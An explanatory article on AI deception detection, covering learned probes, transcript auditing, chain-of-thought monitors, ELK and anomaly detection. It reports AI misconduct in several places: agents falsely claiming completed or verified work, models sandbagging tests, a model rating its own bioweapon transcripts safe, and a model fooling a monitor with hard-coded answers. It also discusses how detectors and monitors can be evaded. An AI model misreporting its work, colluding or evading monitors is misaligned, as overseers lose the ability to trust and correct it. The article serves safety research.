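# Can AI systems learn to detect deception by AI without formal proofs?

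## What deception is and what a detector does

In AI safety research, deception detection is the attempt to tell whether an AI model is misleading the people who use or test it. A deception detector is any method that classifies a model's output or behaviour as deceptive or honest. People who give a long task to an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as email or a code editor) mostly see only the agent's own account of what it did, and want to know when that account is false. Developers also worry that a model may behave well in safety tests because it is being tested. Researchers disagree about whether a detector can be trained on examples, roughly as a spam filter is, or needs a guarantee that holds in every case.

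### One false report and four names for it

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a family of language models, describes an incident inside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family, edited a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation although, according to the automated monitor that reported the incident, it knew that it had not. When challenged, the model looked again and found that its script had assigned the known target value instead of computing it from the integral.

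The term for that false sentence depends on what the model believed and was trying to do when it wrote it. If the model had run the script, seen the right number and concluded that the integral worked, the sentence would be an error, because the model believed its claim and was trying to report truthfully. If it had looked at no output and written "verified" because drafts of this sort usually contain the word, the sentence would be a hallucination. *AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), uses that term for content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source material. The term doesn't assume that the model believed otherwise or was trying to gain anything from the reader.

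A lie is a statement that the model making it believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses nearly this definition but also requires that the statement actually be false. The model must know that it is lying in the context where it speaks; having answered the same question correctly in another conversation is not enough. Unlike lying, strategic deception requires a motive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines it as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. A model can do this without saying anything false, for example by writing a report in which every line is true but the step that failed is left out.

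From the published evidence, the research draft looks like a lie, but it is less clear that it was strategic deception. The monitor judged what the model knew from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. There is less evidence about the model's aim. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding work mainly to overeagerness to finish the task and a permissive reading of instructions. It reserves its highest severity level for acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and had observed none of those from this model.

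Often the only evidence is a record of what the model did and said. In one test in *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clear out a mailbox. It used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The execution record proves the report false but does not show what the model believed. *AgentDecept* therefore labels behaviour, not intent: falsification for an explicit false claim, concealment for omitting a known material fact, and equivocation for wording that plays down a known problem. An agent that fails and admits it counts as honest.

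Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, avoid the word deception. They call a run "completion-unfaithful" if the final report claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task but the record doesn't support that claim, regardless of what went on inside the model. Chen and colleagues also try to do without intent. Their functional definition calls a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the signaller's own, the receiver acts rationally on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the signaller. But comparing the receiver's belief with the signaller's brings back some of what the definition was meant to avoid.

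False completion reports are common enough for these choices to matter. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which checks agents' claims by re-deriving their results, confirmed between 17 and 55 false completion claims per model, some of them in runs that passed every check. About half of Sonnet's were "soft", meaning that the agent declared that all checks had passed when its own numbers were below the required threshold, but there was no concrete defect behind the claim. A detector that learns from such cases learns to spot overclaiming, which may or may not teach it anything about lying.

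### Levels of deception

Smith and his co-authors borrow a scale of deception from Mitchell and Thompson's (1986) research on animals. The lowest level is passive deception, where the misleading signal is part of what the thing is, as with a stick insect that cannot stop looking like a stick. Their AI example is an image generator, which does not decide to fool anything but is rewarded in training for pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

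Conditioned deception responds to circumstances, but instinct or habit is enough to explain it. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) can likewise give a language model the habit of answering incorrectly whenever the user's name is Alice, without the model trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

In tactical deception, the deceiver acts in order to affect another mind. Biologists have documented sophisticated social deception in primates and corvids. The AI counterpart would be a model that underperforms on a test because it reasons that a poor score makes it more likely to be deployed.

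Researchers can test whether a behaviour is a habit or a tactic by changing what the target believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who has plainly stopped believing it, habit is the better explanation. The equivalent test for the research draft would be to repeat the task with a reader who is certain to rerun the script, and see whether the claim of verification disappears. The result would still need interpreting, because it is hard to establish what a model believes about a situation described to it.

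They want detectors for the tactical level because ordinary methods can deal with much of the rest. For instance, developers can measure flattery and train models to flatter less, but a model that deceives tactically might interfere with the measurement.

### Four families of detector

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods read its internals. The simplest black-box method is to read the transcript and compare what the model claimed with what happened. In *AgentDecept*, a language model does this as an auditor. It first extracts the agent's claims, the tool results and any disclosures, turn by turn. It then judges each claim against the evidence the agent had at that point, so the output of code run in one turn counts as known only from the next turn. Each run gets three independent judgements, to guard against a single mistaken one. However, a more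 capable model can fool this kind of monitor. FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, built a model that hard-codes the answer to a programming test and gives a dubious justification for it. A small monitor model accepted the solution even when warned about that trick.

Another approach is to question the model afterwards, for example by asking "did you lie?". Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) instead asked unrelated yes-or-no questions, recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, and trained a classifier on the pattern. This assumes that having just lied shifts those probabilities in a recognisable way. Questioning works badly on a model that keeps lying when questioned. FAR.AI's team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question and to deny having any such goal.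 It denied the goal convincingly to a questioner who lacked the required password.

When a model reasons in text, a monitor can read its chain of thought, and OpenAI uses this method to judge misalignment in its agents' coding work. The company compared monitors that received only the reasoning, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. But the reasoning alone can also mislead. On tasks with broken tools, GPT-5.6 Sol often treated the failure as temporary or planned to be open about it, then presented unverified work as complete in its final answer, which a reasoning-only monitor doesn't receive.

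Probing is the white-box method. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a network's activations, the numbers it computes at every layer as it processes text. FAR.AI's team argues that a model which keeps a false story consistent across many situations probably has to represent the truth it is hiding, so there is evidence inside the model even when its text shows no sign of deception. A simple probe also has no goals that a dishonest model could appeal to. However, it can learn the wrong feature, and the usual linear probe can extract only what the network encodes linearly.

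### How a probe learns

Researchers start with a set of transcripts and label each one deceptive or honest. They run a model over every transcript and record its activations at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, h. They then fit one weight for each number (together, w) and a constant b, so that the score

p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for the deceptive transcripts and near 0 for the honest ones. Here w · h is the weighted sum of the activations, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model itself does not change. Scoring a new transcript takes one more weighted sum, which is why probes are so cheap to run.

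Xu and colleagues trained their probe on 3,210 episodes, 940 of them unfaithful, from three small open models. The unfaithful episodes came from tasks that the environment had made impossible. For these tasks, a person read the final report and marked whether it claimed success. The probe's inputs are activations from the first step, when the model receives the task; a weighted average of activations over recent steps; and activations from the last step, when the model reports its result. The labels don't record whether the model knew that its report was false.

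The source of the text matters too. Examples are on-policy if the model under study produced them and off-policy if they came from someone or something else. Zhang and colleagues built their probes by replaying other models' transcripts, along with some synthetic dialogues, through GLM-4.7-Flash and reading that model's activations. Such a probe may well detect deception in the text, but it has no access to the state of the model that did the deceiving.

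### Scores and error rates

Suppose a probe scores ten transcripts. The five deceptive ones get 0.95, 0.88, 0.71, 0.62 and 0.34, and the five honest ones get 0.66, 0.41, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08. Pairing every deceptive transcript with every honest one makes 25 pairs, and the deceptive transcript has the higher score in 22 of them. That share, 0.88, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Cooney and colleagues report that Pacchiardi's classifier reached 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal.

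AUROC measures only ranking. To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold above which the detector flags a case. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive cases flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases flagged.

| Flag scores above | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
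| 0.7 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Many studies report balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest cases that are not flagged. In this example it is 0.8 on every row, although the three settings would create very different workloads for whoever investigates the flags. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how rare deception is in the traffic.

Ten transcripts are also far too few to establish a low false positive rate. With five honest examples, the smallest observable rate above zero is 20%. Published work often reports the share of deceptive cases a detector catches when the false positive rate is fixed at 1%, and this share depends heavily on the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their probes caught at least 96% of deceptive cases at that setting. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found a discrepancy in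 the released code for calibrating the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

### Proof, worst case and tested reliability

Even a very low error rate doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on cases unlike those in the test. How much that matters depends on whether the detector must be proved sound or only needs to work on the cases that actually occur.

A formal proof would start from an exact definition of lying and an exact description of the network, and show mathematically that the detector flags every lie the network could tell. To be useful, it would also have to show that false alarms are limited, because a detector could catch every lie by flagging every statement. The methods described above have been tested, but none has such a proof.

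Like a formal proof, a worst-case argument aims to cover every case a method could meet, but it is less formal. It gives reasons to think that the method works, and a single plausible counterexample defeats it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains the kind of counterexample that worries people. Suppose trainers reward a model for correct answers to questions whose answers they know. If their list of answers contains no mistakes, a model that tells the truth and a model that says whatever the trainers believe both earn full marks, so training favours neither. The two models give different answers only on questions that the trainers would get wrong. This problem is the starting point of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), a research programme that Paul Christiano worked on at the Alignment Research Center.

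Tested reliability requires measured error rates on a range of cases, plus some reason to think that future cases will resemble them. People disagree about the second requirement. In *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (2022), Christiano defended testing. He argued that if a method depends on understanding a model's internals, researchers can check whether they can build that understanding in models that are not yet dangerous. Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, expected methods that work in the laboratory to fail in the real world. He argued that a model that can take notes on the internet may come to store what it knows outside its own weights, where tools for reading the network would miss it. Christiano asked why that ability should arrive at about the same time as catastrophe, and not earlier, when researchers could still study it.

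Tested reliability also comes in degrees. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that a detector adds a useful signal to other auditing tools even if it picks up general misbehaviour more than lying, from a "strong hope", that it can support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% probability. Even the strong hope is not a worst-case guarantee, because it allows up to a one-in-twenty chance that the claim is wrong. It is still demanding, and people most want it for highly capable models with misaligned goals of their own, of which researchers so far have no examples to test on.

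## The view that deception can be learned from examples

The argument for training a detector on examples, with no definition of lying and no proof, rests on four premises:

1. People learn to recognise deception from cases, without a definition.
2. Language models have absorbed the same concept from human text.
3. The lies that occur in practice come out of ordinary training and use. No all-powerful opponent has picked them to defeat the detector.
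4. Researchers can test a method on weaker models before anyone relies on it for stronger ones.

If all four are true, a detector trained on a modest collection of lies should recognise most new ones, and its error rates in testing should be a fair guide to its error rates in use. Nobody would have to show that it catches every possible lie.

### Categories without definitions

Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind when it reflects how the world is organised and not just how people sort it. Gold is a standard example. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and this explains gold's other properties, so a chemist who has examined a few samples can predict how the next one will behave. There is no known feature that all cases of deception share and that explains their other properties in this way.

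The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account, which also covers biological species. On his view, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together, although no single property is essential. Deception fits this account better. Anyone who keeps up a false story has to remember both the truth and the story, avoid claims that the listener can check, and keep later statements consistent with earlier ones. These demands are much the same whatever the lie is about, so they should leave similar traces. A lie told out of habit involves fewer of these demands, so there is less reason to expect it to resemble other lies.

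The psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. For example, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. A learner can compare a new case with typical members, or prototypes, without a rule that settles every case. When someone who took money says "I never touched the money", that is a typical case of deception. A true but carefully incomplete answer is a borderline case, and people may disagree about whether it is deceptive while still agreeing that the lie is.

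Here, a natural category is a group whose members share enough features that a learner can recognise new members from a few examples, without a definition. If deception is a natural category, the lack of an agreed definition doesn't rule out building a detector, which should do well on typical lies and worse on marginal ones.

However, knowing what a lie is doesn't guarantee being able to spot one. A parent who watched a child knock over a vase easily recognises "it was the cat" as a lie, but one who was in another room has much less evidence, despite understanding equally well what a lie is.

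### Whether language models share the concept

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has given a reason to expect machines to form roughly the categories that people use. His natural abstraction hypothesis, introduced in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that for most systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system. For example, the air in a tyre consists of an enormous number of molecules, but a driver only needs to know the pressure. He also hypothesises that a wide variety of learners, including neural networks, will arrive at approximately the same summaries, and that these are the concepts humans already use.

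This could extend to deception. A week after a false report, whether the writer knew it was false usually matters much more than the exact wording, because it affects how far to trust the writer's other reports and what will happen when somebody checks. A system trained to predict human text would benefit from tracking this, since novels, court records and online arguments are hard to predict without telling lies from mistakes.

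*Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions*, a short research proposal, connects the natural abstraction hypothesis to ELK, the programme on getting models to report what they know. If the hypothesis holds, translating between a model's concepts and human ones should be fairly easy, especially for models that learn from human language. The hard case of ELK, where the two sets of concepts don't match, might then never come up in practice.

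Commenting on *The natural abstraction hypothesis: implications and evidence*, Wentworth gave at least an 85% probability that the hypothesis is true and covers the things humans care about. He was less certain that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. That uncertainty seems to apply to part of the concept of deception. What the speaker believed and was trying to do are facts about the speaker, but whether an omission was deceptive can depend on what the listener was entitled to be told, which is partly a matter of norms.

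The hypothesis is also far from established. Wentworth presented it as an empirical claim and said that the tools for testing it didn't yet exist, so he was starting a project to build them. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time people work in the field.

There is a more practical reason to think that the knowledge in language models helps. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* observes that a monitor built on a pretrained language model starts with broad knowledge of the world, so before any special training it tends to generalise better than a linear probe that starts from random weights. But a model that understands deception when it reads about a swindler may not use the same internal representation when it writes a false report itself, and only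 experiments on probes can show whether it does.

### A worked example with five cues

Suppose a detector checks an AI agent's reports for five cues, such as a vague description of the method or a result that matches the target suspiciously well. Each cue appears in 80% of lies and 20% of honest answers, and the cues are independent: among lies, seeing one cue doesn't make another more likely, and the same goes for honest answers. The detector flags any answer with three or more. The chance that it catches a lie is the chance of exactly three cues, plus exactly four, plus all five:

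10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 in the same sum gives a false positive rate of about 6%. A detector that used only one of the cues would miss a fifth of lies and flag a fifth of honest answers. None of the five cues defines lying, but together they detect it quite well, as the natural-category argument predicts.

Suppose models start to tell a new kind of lie, in which some of the cues appear only as often as in honest answers.

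| Cues that still work | New lies caught | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 6% |
| 4 | 85% | 6% |
| 3 | 65% | 6% |
| 2 | 35% | 6% |
| 1 | 15% | 6% |
| 0 | 6% | 6% |

Losing one cue does little harm, but losing three cuts the share of lies caught to about 35%. The false-alarm rate in the right-hand column stays the same, because honest answers haven't changed, so a developer who monitors only false alarms would think the detector was working as well as ever. Lowering the threshold to two cues would bring the share of new lies caught back up to 80%, but it would also flag 26% of honest answers.

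The developer needs labelled examples of the new lie to notice the problem. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are hard to get for strategic deception, and that without them it is difficult to test whether a detector generalises.

Assuming that the cues are independent is also optimistic. If all five were the same cue described in different ways, using all of them would be no better than using one. Even cues that are independent among familiar lies can fail together on new ones. If all five arise because keeping up a false story takes effort, a model that can do this without effort might show none of them. So the number of cues matters less than the number of separate reasons for expecting them.

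### Who chooses the lies, and what testing can show

How much the detection rate falls on new lies depends partly on how those lies arise. If they differ from the old ones more or less by accident, a lie that loses three of five cues at once should be fairly unusual. But an opponent who knew all five cues would remove them.

Most of the deception developers have caught so far looks more like accident. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour in coding work to overeagerness to finish the task. That pressure acts in much the same way on many tasks, so the lies it produces should resemble each other. A model that deceives tactically is harder to detect, because it chooses when to lie and may try to avoid notice. But it isn't all-powerful, since it usually hasn't seen the detector and can't test many versions of a lie to find one that gets through.

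Paul Christiano defended testing in a December 2022 exchange with Gabriel Alfour, although his own work on ELK aims for methods that work even in the worst case. Conjecture posted the transcript in February 2024. They discussed alignment methods in general rather than lie detectors, but much of the argument applies to both.

Christiano distinguished two problems. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated. He thought researchers could almost certainly study it in the laboratory in advance, and could measure clearly whether a remedy was working. Deceptive alignment means behaving well in training to pursue other goals later. He thought there was a better than 50% chance that researchers could study this in the same way if it turned out to be a real problem, but conceded that it might never show up in the laboratory. His general advice was to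 look for methods that have no particular reason to fail just when systems become dangerous.

Alfour's main worry was that a system may at some point begin to represent its knowledge or values in a qualitatively different way, and methods that worked before will stop working. This would be a problem even if it didn't coincide with a catastrophe, as long as it happened too late for anyone to study it properly. Christiano replied that models represent information in new ways all the time. If so, researchers can study plenty of these changes beforehand.

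Alfour then offered a thought experiment. A supervising AI and its human partners are good at judging plans that reach one day ahead. The AI that makes the plans learns to avoid bad one-day plans, then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a harmful plan that the supervisors approve. Christiano objected that Alfour hadn't explained how the planner gets better while the supervisor stays the same. In the setup Christiano had in mind, the two are parts of one network and learn from the same data.

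If that is right, a detector that draws on the model's current representations has a better chance of keeping up as the model improves than one trained on last year's model and never updated.

Alfour's argument is stronger for models that store what they know outside their own weights. Christiano agreed that a model using something as simple as pencil and paper could, in principle, deliberately disempower people without representing that fact internally. But the difficulty is limited even there, because notes are text, and a monitor can read them unless the model has disguised their meaning.

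Christiano also raised a problem for his own side. Language models learn from the internet, which contains a great deal of implicit human supervision, so a method might work until models pass human level and then fail. Experiments that simulate future oversight by pairing today's models with artificially weak overseers could miss this failure. The human text that gives models a concept of deception may also make the test results too optimistic.

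FAR.AI's team sees detection as a way to get more chances to learn. It mainly fears that a misaligned model will deceive its evaluators, pass, and then do harm once deployed. The team says a reliable lie detector would expose many such models during evaluation, provided the evaluations are comprehensive in other respects. Developers could then fix the training method and try again.

### The human record

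People have the concept of deception and a lifetime of examples, yet they are poor at catching lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and mistook 39% of truthful statements for lies. If examples were enough to learn to detect deception, people should do better.

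The judges worked under hard conditions, though. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges knew the speaker, had training or used any equipment. The remaining studies involved brief encounters with strangers, so the 54% doesn't measure how well a spouse or an auditor who has the accounts would do.

A later meta-analysis by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people rarely rely on the wrong cues. They fail to detect lies mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly. People's intuitive notions of deception were also more accurate than their explicit knowledge about it, which lends some support to the idea that people learn the category without a definition.

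Statistical formulas extract more information from the same behaviour. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) pooled 144 samples in which researchers had predicted lying from two or more cues, and estimated that such formulas would classify about 68% of new statements correctly. On average, the strongest single cue in a sample had a correlation of 0.43 with lying, and all the cues together had a correlation of 0.52. Each imaginary cue in the five-cue example, with its 80/20 split, would have a correlation of 0.6 if lies and truths were equally common. Real human cues are therefore weaker, and adding more of them helps less.

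Hartwig and Bond also found that lies were about equally detectable whether the liar was a student or not, strongly motivated or not, and talking about feelings or facts. This seems encouraging for learning from examples, but it doesn't show that one detector works everywhere, because researchers fitted a separate formula to each sample. Lies told to the police and lies told in a psychology laboratory could be equally detectable through different cues, and the meta-analysis didn't test whether the cues differed.

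The polygraph does better than unaided judges, at least under favourable conditions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) drew on 57 studies of questions about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It concluded that the tests perform "well above chance, though well below perfection" on examinees untrained in countermeasures. The committee thought that the studies overestimated the polygraph's accuracy in practice.

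It explains the polygraph's limits partly by the fact that the bodily responses the instrument measures aren't specific to deception. Fear of being disbelieved can produce them in an honest person, and a dishonest person can alter them deliberately. Researchers had also never developed a tested theory of why the responses occur, which made it very hard to apply results from one setting to another. A detector trained on AI transcripts could have the same problems if it learned to respond to something that merely accompanies lying in the training examples.

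The National Research Council was even more doubtful about screening employees for unknown offences. A specific question such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear true answer, but a general question about whether someone has ever revealed secrets is open to interpretation, and the examiner often can't find out the truth afterwards. Similarly, asking an AI agent whether it ran a script is a specific question, while asking whether it has hidden goals is a general one. Good results on specific questions don't establish much about general ones.

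### What investigators can do with a model

Defenders of learned detection reply that people have a poor record of detecting lies because investigators can see and do so little with a human subject, and that they can see and do much more with a model. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* recommends increasing the differences between liars and truth-tellers rather than teaching people better cues. Investigators can do this in several ways with a model.

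An investigator can rerun the same task many times, changing one detail or nothing at all. In the five-cue example, a single reading catches the new lie, for which only two cues work, 35% of the time. Over 20 reruns, an honest model would show about 20 cues, and a model that told the new lie each time would show about 44. With a cut-off at 32 cues, the investigator would catch more than 99% of the lying models and flag fewer than 1% of the honest ones. These figures assume that the reruns are independent, but whatever makes an honest answer look suspicious on one run will often do so on the next. A model may also lie only occasionally.

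Investigators can also question many copies of a model in parallel and compare their stories, as the police do with suspects in separate rooms. Copies that invent details may contradict each other, because they cannot rely on the facts to keep their stories consistent. But the copies share the same weights, so they may well invent the same details. They may also protect each other. FAR.AI's team built a model that gave accurate safety judgements on nearly all transcripts, but always judged its own transcripts safe when they contained help with bioweapons. The transcripts did not name the model that had written them.

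Reading a model's internals has no close human equivalent. A polygraph records sweat and heartbeat, which are only indirectly related to what a person believes, whereas a probe examines the computation that produces the model's answer. FAR.AI's team says that studying a model only from the outside has already proved inadequate in some tests. In an auditing game at Anthropic, the team that could only query the model failed to find its hidden misbehaviour.

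The same team suggests another technique, which couldn't be used on a person. An investigator would write the model's answer for it, then check whether a detector classifies that answer as a lie. For example, the investigator could ask the model whether it had answered everything as a fully informed user would expect, and fill in "yes" as its reply. The model couldn't avoid the test by refusing to answer or by wording its answer carefully. It is not yet known whether detectors work on answers that a model didn't choose.

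## The view that detection must hold in the worst case

Researchers can test a detector only on lies that someone can recognise and label, and those tests reveal little about how it would handle lies that nobody could recognise. Some researchers therefore want a method that would work however a model turns out to think. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, rejects an algorithm if ARC can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down". Others go further and want formal proofs.

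### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem with an imaginary vault. The vault holds a diamond and an array of locks, motors and sensors too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, which outputs what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

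Footage of a convincing fake looks the same as footage of the real diamond. But if the predictor predicts what the camera will show by modelling how someone swaps the diamond for a fake, it contains the information that the diamond is gone. ELK is the problem of extracting that information.

An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple situations, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to spot, and hope that it also answers honestly in situations they can't follow. An honest reporter would provide most of what a lie detector needs, since an investigator could compare its answers with what the model told the user, but it wouldn't reveal why the model had said something false.

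### Two reporters with the same score

Here the two tied strategies, telling the truth and saying what the trainers believe, correspond to two reporters. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal state, z, into human terms, giving the answer T(z). The human simulator uses only the footage, v, and the actions, a, to work out what a person who saw them would believe, giving the answer H(v, a).

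The training labels come from people who see the footage and the actions, so each label is also H(v, a). If ℓ is the penalty for an answer that differs from the label, the average losses over N training questions are

translator: (1/N) Σ ℓ(T(zᵢ), H(vᵢ, aᵢ))

simulator: (1/N) Σ ℓ(H(vᵢ, aᵢ), H(vᵢ, aᵢ)) = 0

Wherever people can tell what happened, human belief matches the truth, so T(zᵢ) = H(vᵢ, aᵢ) and the translator's loss is zero too. The table gives their answers in five cases.

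| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens | A photograph with visible edges | No | No |
| A thief swaps in a perfect fake between two frames | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |
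| A thief alters the camera by a method unknown to people | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

Adding the last two cases to the training set would make matters worse, because people would wrongly label them "yes" and training would penalise the translator for answering correctly. With one such mistake among 1,000 labels, the simulator would match all 1,000 and the translator 999. If there are no mistakes, the outcome depends on which of them is easier for the network to learn.

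Translation may not be easier. A person may think of the diamond's location as a single fact with a few possible values, such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The predictor might instead track what is at every point in space. Translating between these two only requires searching all the points for the diamond and reporting the matching value. Christiano and colleagues worry more about mismatches where the predictor's concepts have no simple relation to human ones. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, such mismatches should be rare.

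### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for better training methods by playing a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a situation where it might fail, along with the bad reporter it would produce there. The builder can object that the situation is inconsistent or implausible. If the objection fails, the builder has to propose another method.

In one round, the builder suggests having one person operate the vault and try to fool a second person who is watching. The operator then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, so training now favours the translator. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter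 performs perfectly in training but misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

The builder can also try penalising complexity, which might rule out the simulator because it has to contain a whole model of human understanding. However, that model stays the same size as the AI improves, while the translation from the AI's concepts into human ones may grow. For example, a predictor that reasons about atoms needs a longer translation into "how many people are in the room" than one that reasons about solid objects.

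A penalty for computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a way for this to fail but does not rule out that a clever choice of training data could make the penalty work. It also considers comparing a reporter's answers across similar situations. A reporter that admits to tampering only when the tampering is visible would look suspicious. The breaker can respond with a reporter that has learned to look consistent under every check people can apply.

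"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" counts a failure only when the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The paper doesn't formally define knowledge. It argues that a definition isn't needed yet, because every method so far fails in cases where hardly anyone would dispute what the model knew. It also avoids having to define honesty by sticking to questions about the outside world, such as where the diamond is.

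The builder wins when nobody can think of a plausible way for the method to fail despite trying hard. This is not a proof, since the breaker may have missed something. But a coherent story of how a method could fail counts against it even if the story is unlikely to come true. A method that survived would be ready for experiments.

### Why anyone would set the bar so high

The main reason for this view is the fear, shared by Alfour and by Christiano and colleagues, that a method could stop working when it is too late to study the failure and find a replacement. The clearest example is a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people, which could fail soon after AI passes human level.

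Focusing on the worst case also has a practical advantage, because researchers can reject many methods on paper in the time it would take to build and test one. Proponents even suggest that a worst-case solution could be easier to find than a practical one, since they can work with very simple examples and don't have to wait for experiments.

The drawback of this approach, as the Alignment Research Center acknowledges, is that it may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. In deception detection, for example, a probe could work on every model anyone actually trained because those models all happened to represent falsehood in a similar way. It would lose the builder–breaker game as soon as someone described a model built differently, but people who think tested reliability is enough would still be glad to have it.

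*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* didn't claim that success was likely. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. But the game has some value even if there is no solution, because experimenters can look for the failures it uncovers. The obvious lesson of the vault is to test a lie detector on questions where the model knows something the labelers didn't.

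### Flagging unusual reasons

By 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was pursuing a different way to find out what a model knows. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. In the predicted footage, millions of pixels form a consistent object from several angles over time. There should be an explanation of how the network's calculations produce this pattern. For a predictor that models physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

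Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The footage looks the same, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation that the arrangement of atoms was stable no longer holds. A detector could flag this case without ever having seen a theft.

The same idea might catch a model that is honest in training only because honesty helps it survive. In training, its answers depend on its beliefs because it has decided to report them truthfully. Once deployed, it might start to choose answers for their effects on people. Both kinds of answer use the same parts of the network, but for different reasons. A detector that looks for unfamiliar reasons could therefore catch the model's first lie, when there are no earlier lies from that model to train a detector on. It would presumably also flag some harmless answers given for unfamiliar reasons.

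ARC suggested a simple test in which researchers train a network to do an ordinary task and plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network misbehave on certain inputs. The detector gets examples of ordinary inputs and has to recognise inputs that trigger the backdoor. The test is harder if the detector's designers must choose a method before an attacker decides how to plant the backdoor.

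### Heuristic explanations

Checking whether the usual explanation applies requires a precise account of what an explanation is. ARC doesn't think it could prove that a complex predictor's weights make objects persist over time. It wants a weaker kind of argument, called a heuristic explanation, which estimates how a computation behaves from its structure and treats the computation's parts as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation can turn out to be wrong when someone points out a connection it left out.

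Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 account of the programme, has a good example. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions are all true of its output, and each is true one time in a million. If the structure of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly 3 million runs, while waiting to see a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But if a hidden goal made all three conditions true together, the real probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. So an explanation that overlooks a connection between parts of a model can be wrong in the cases that matter for deception.

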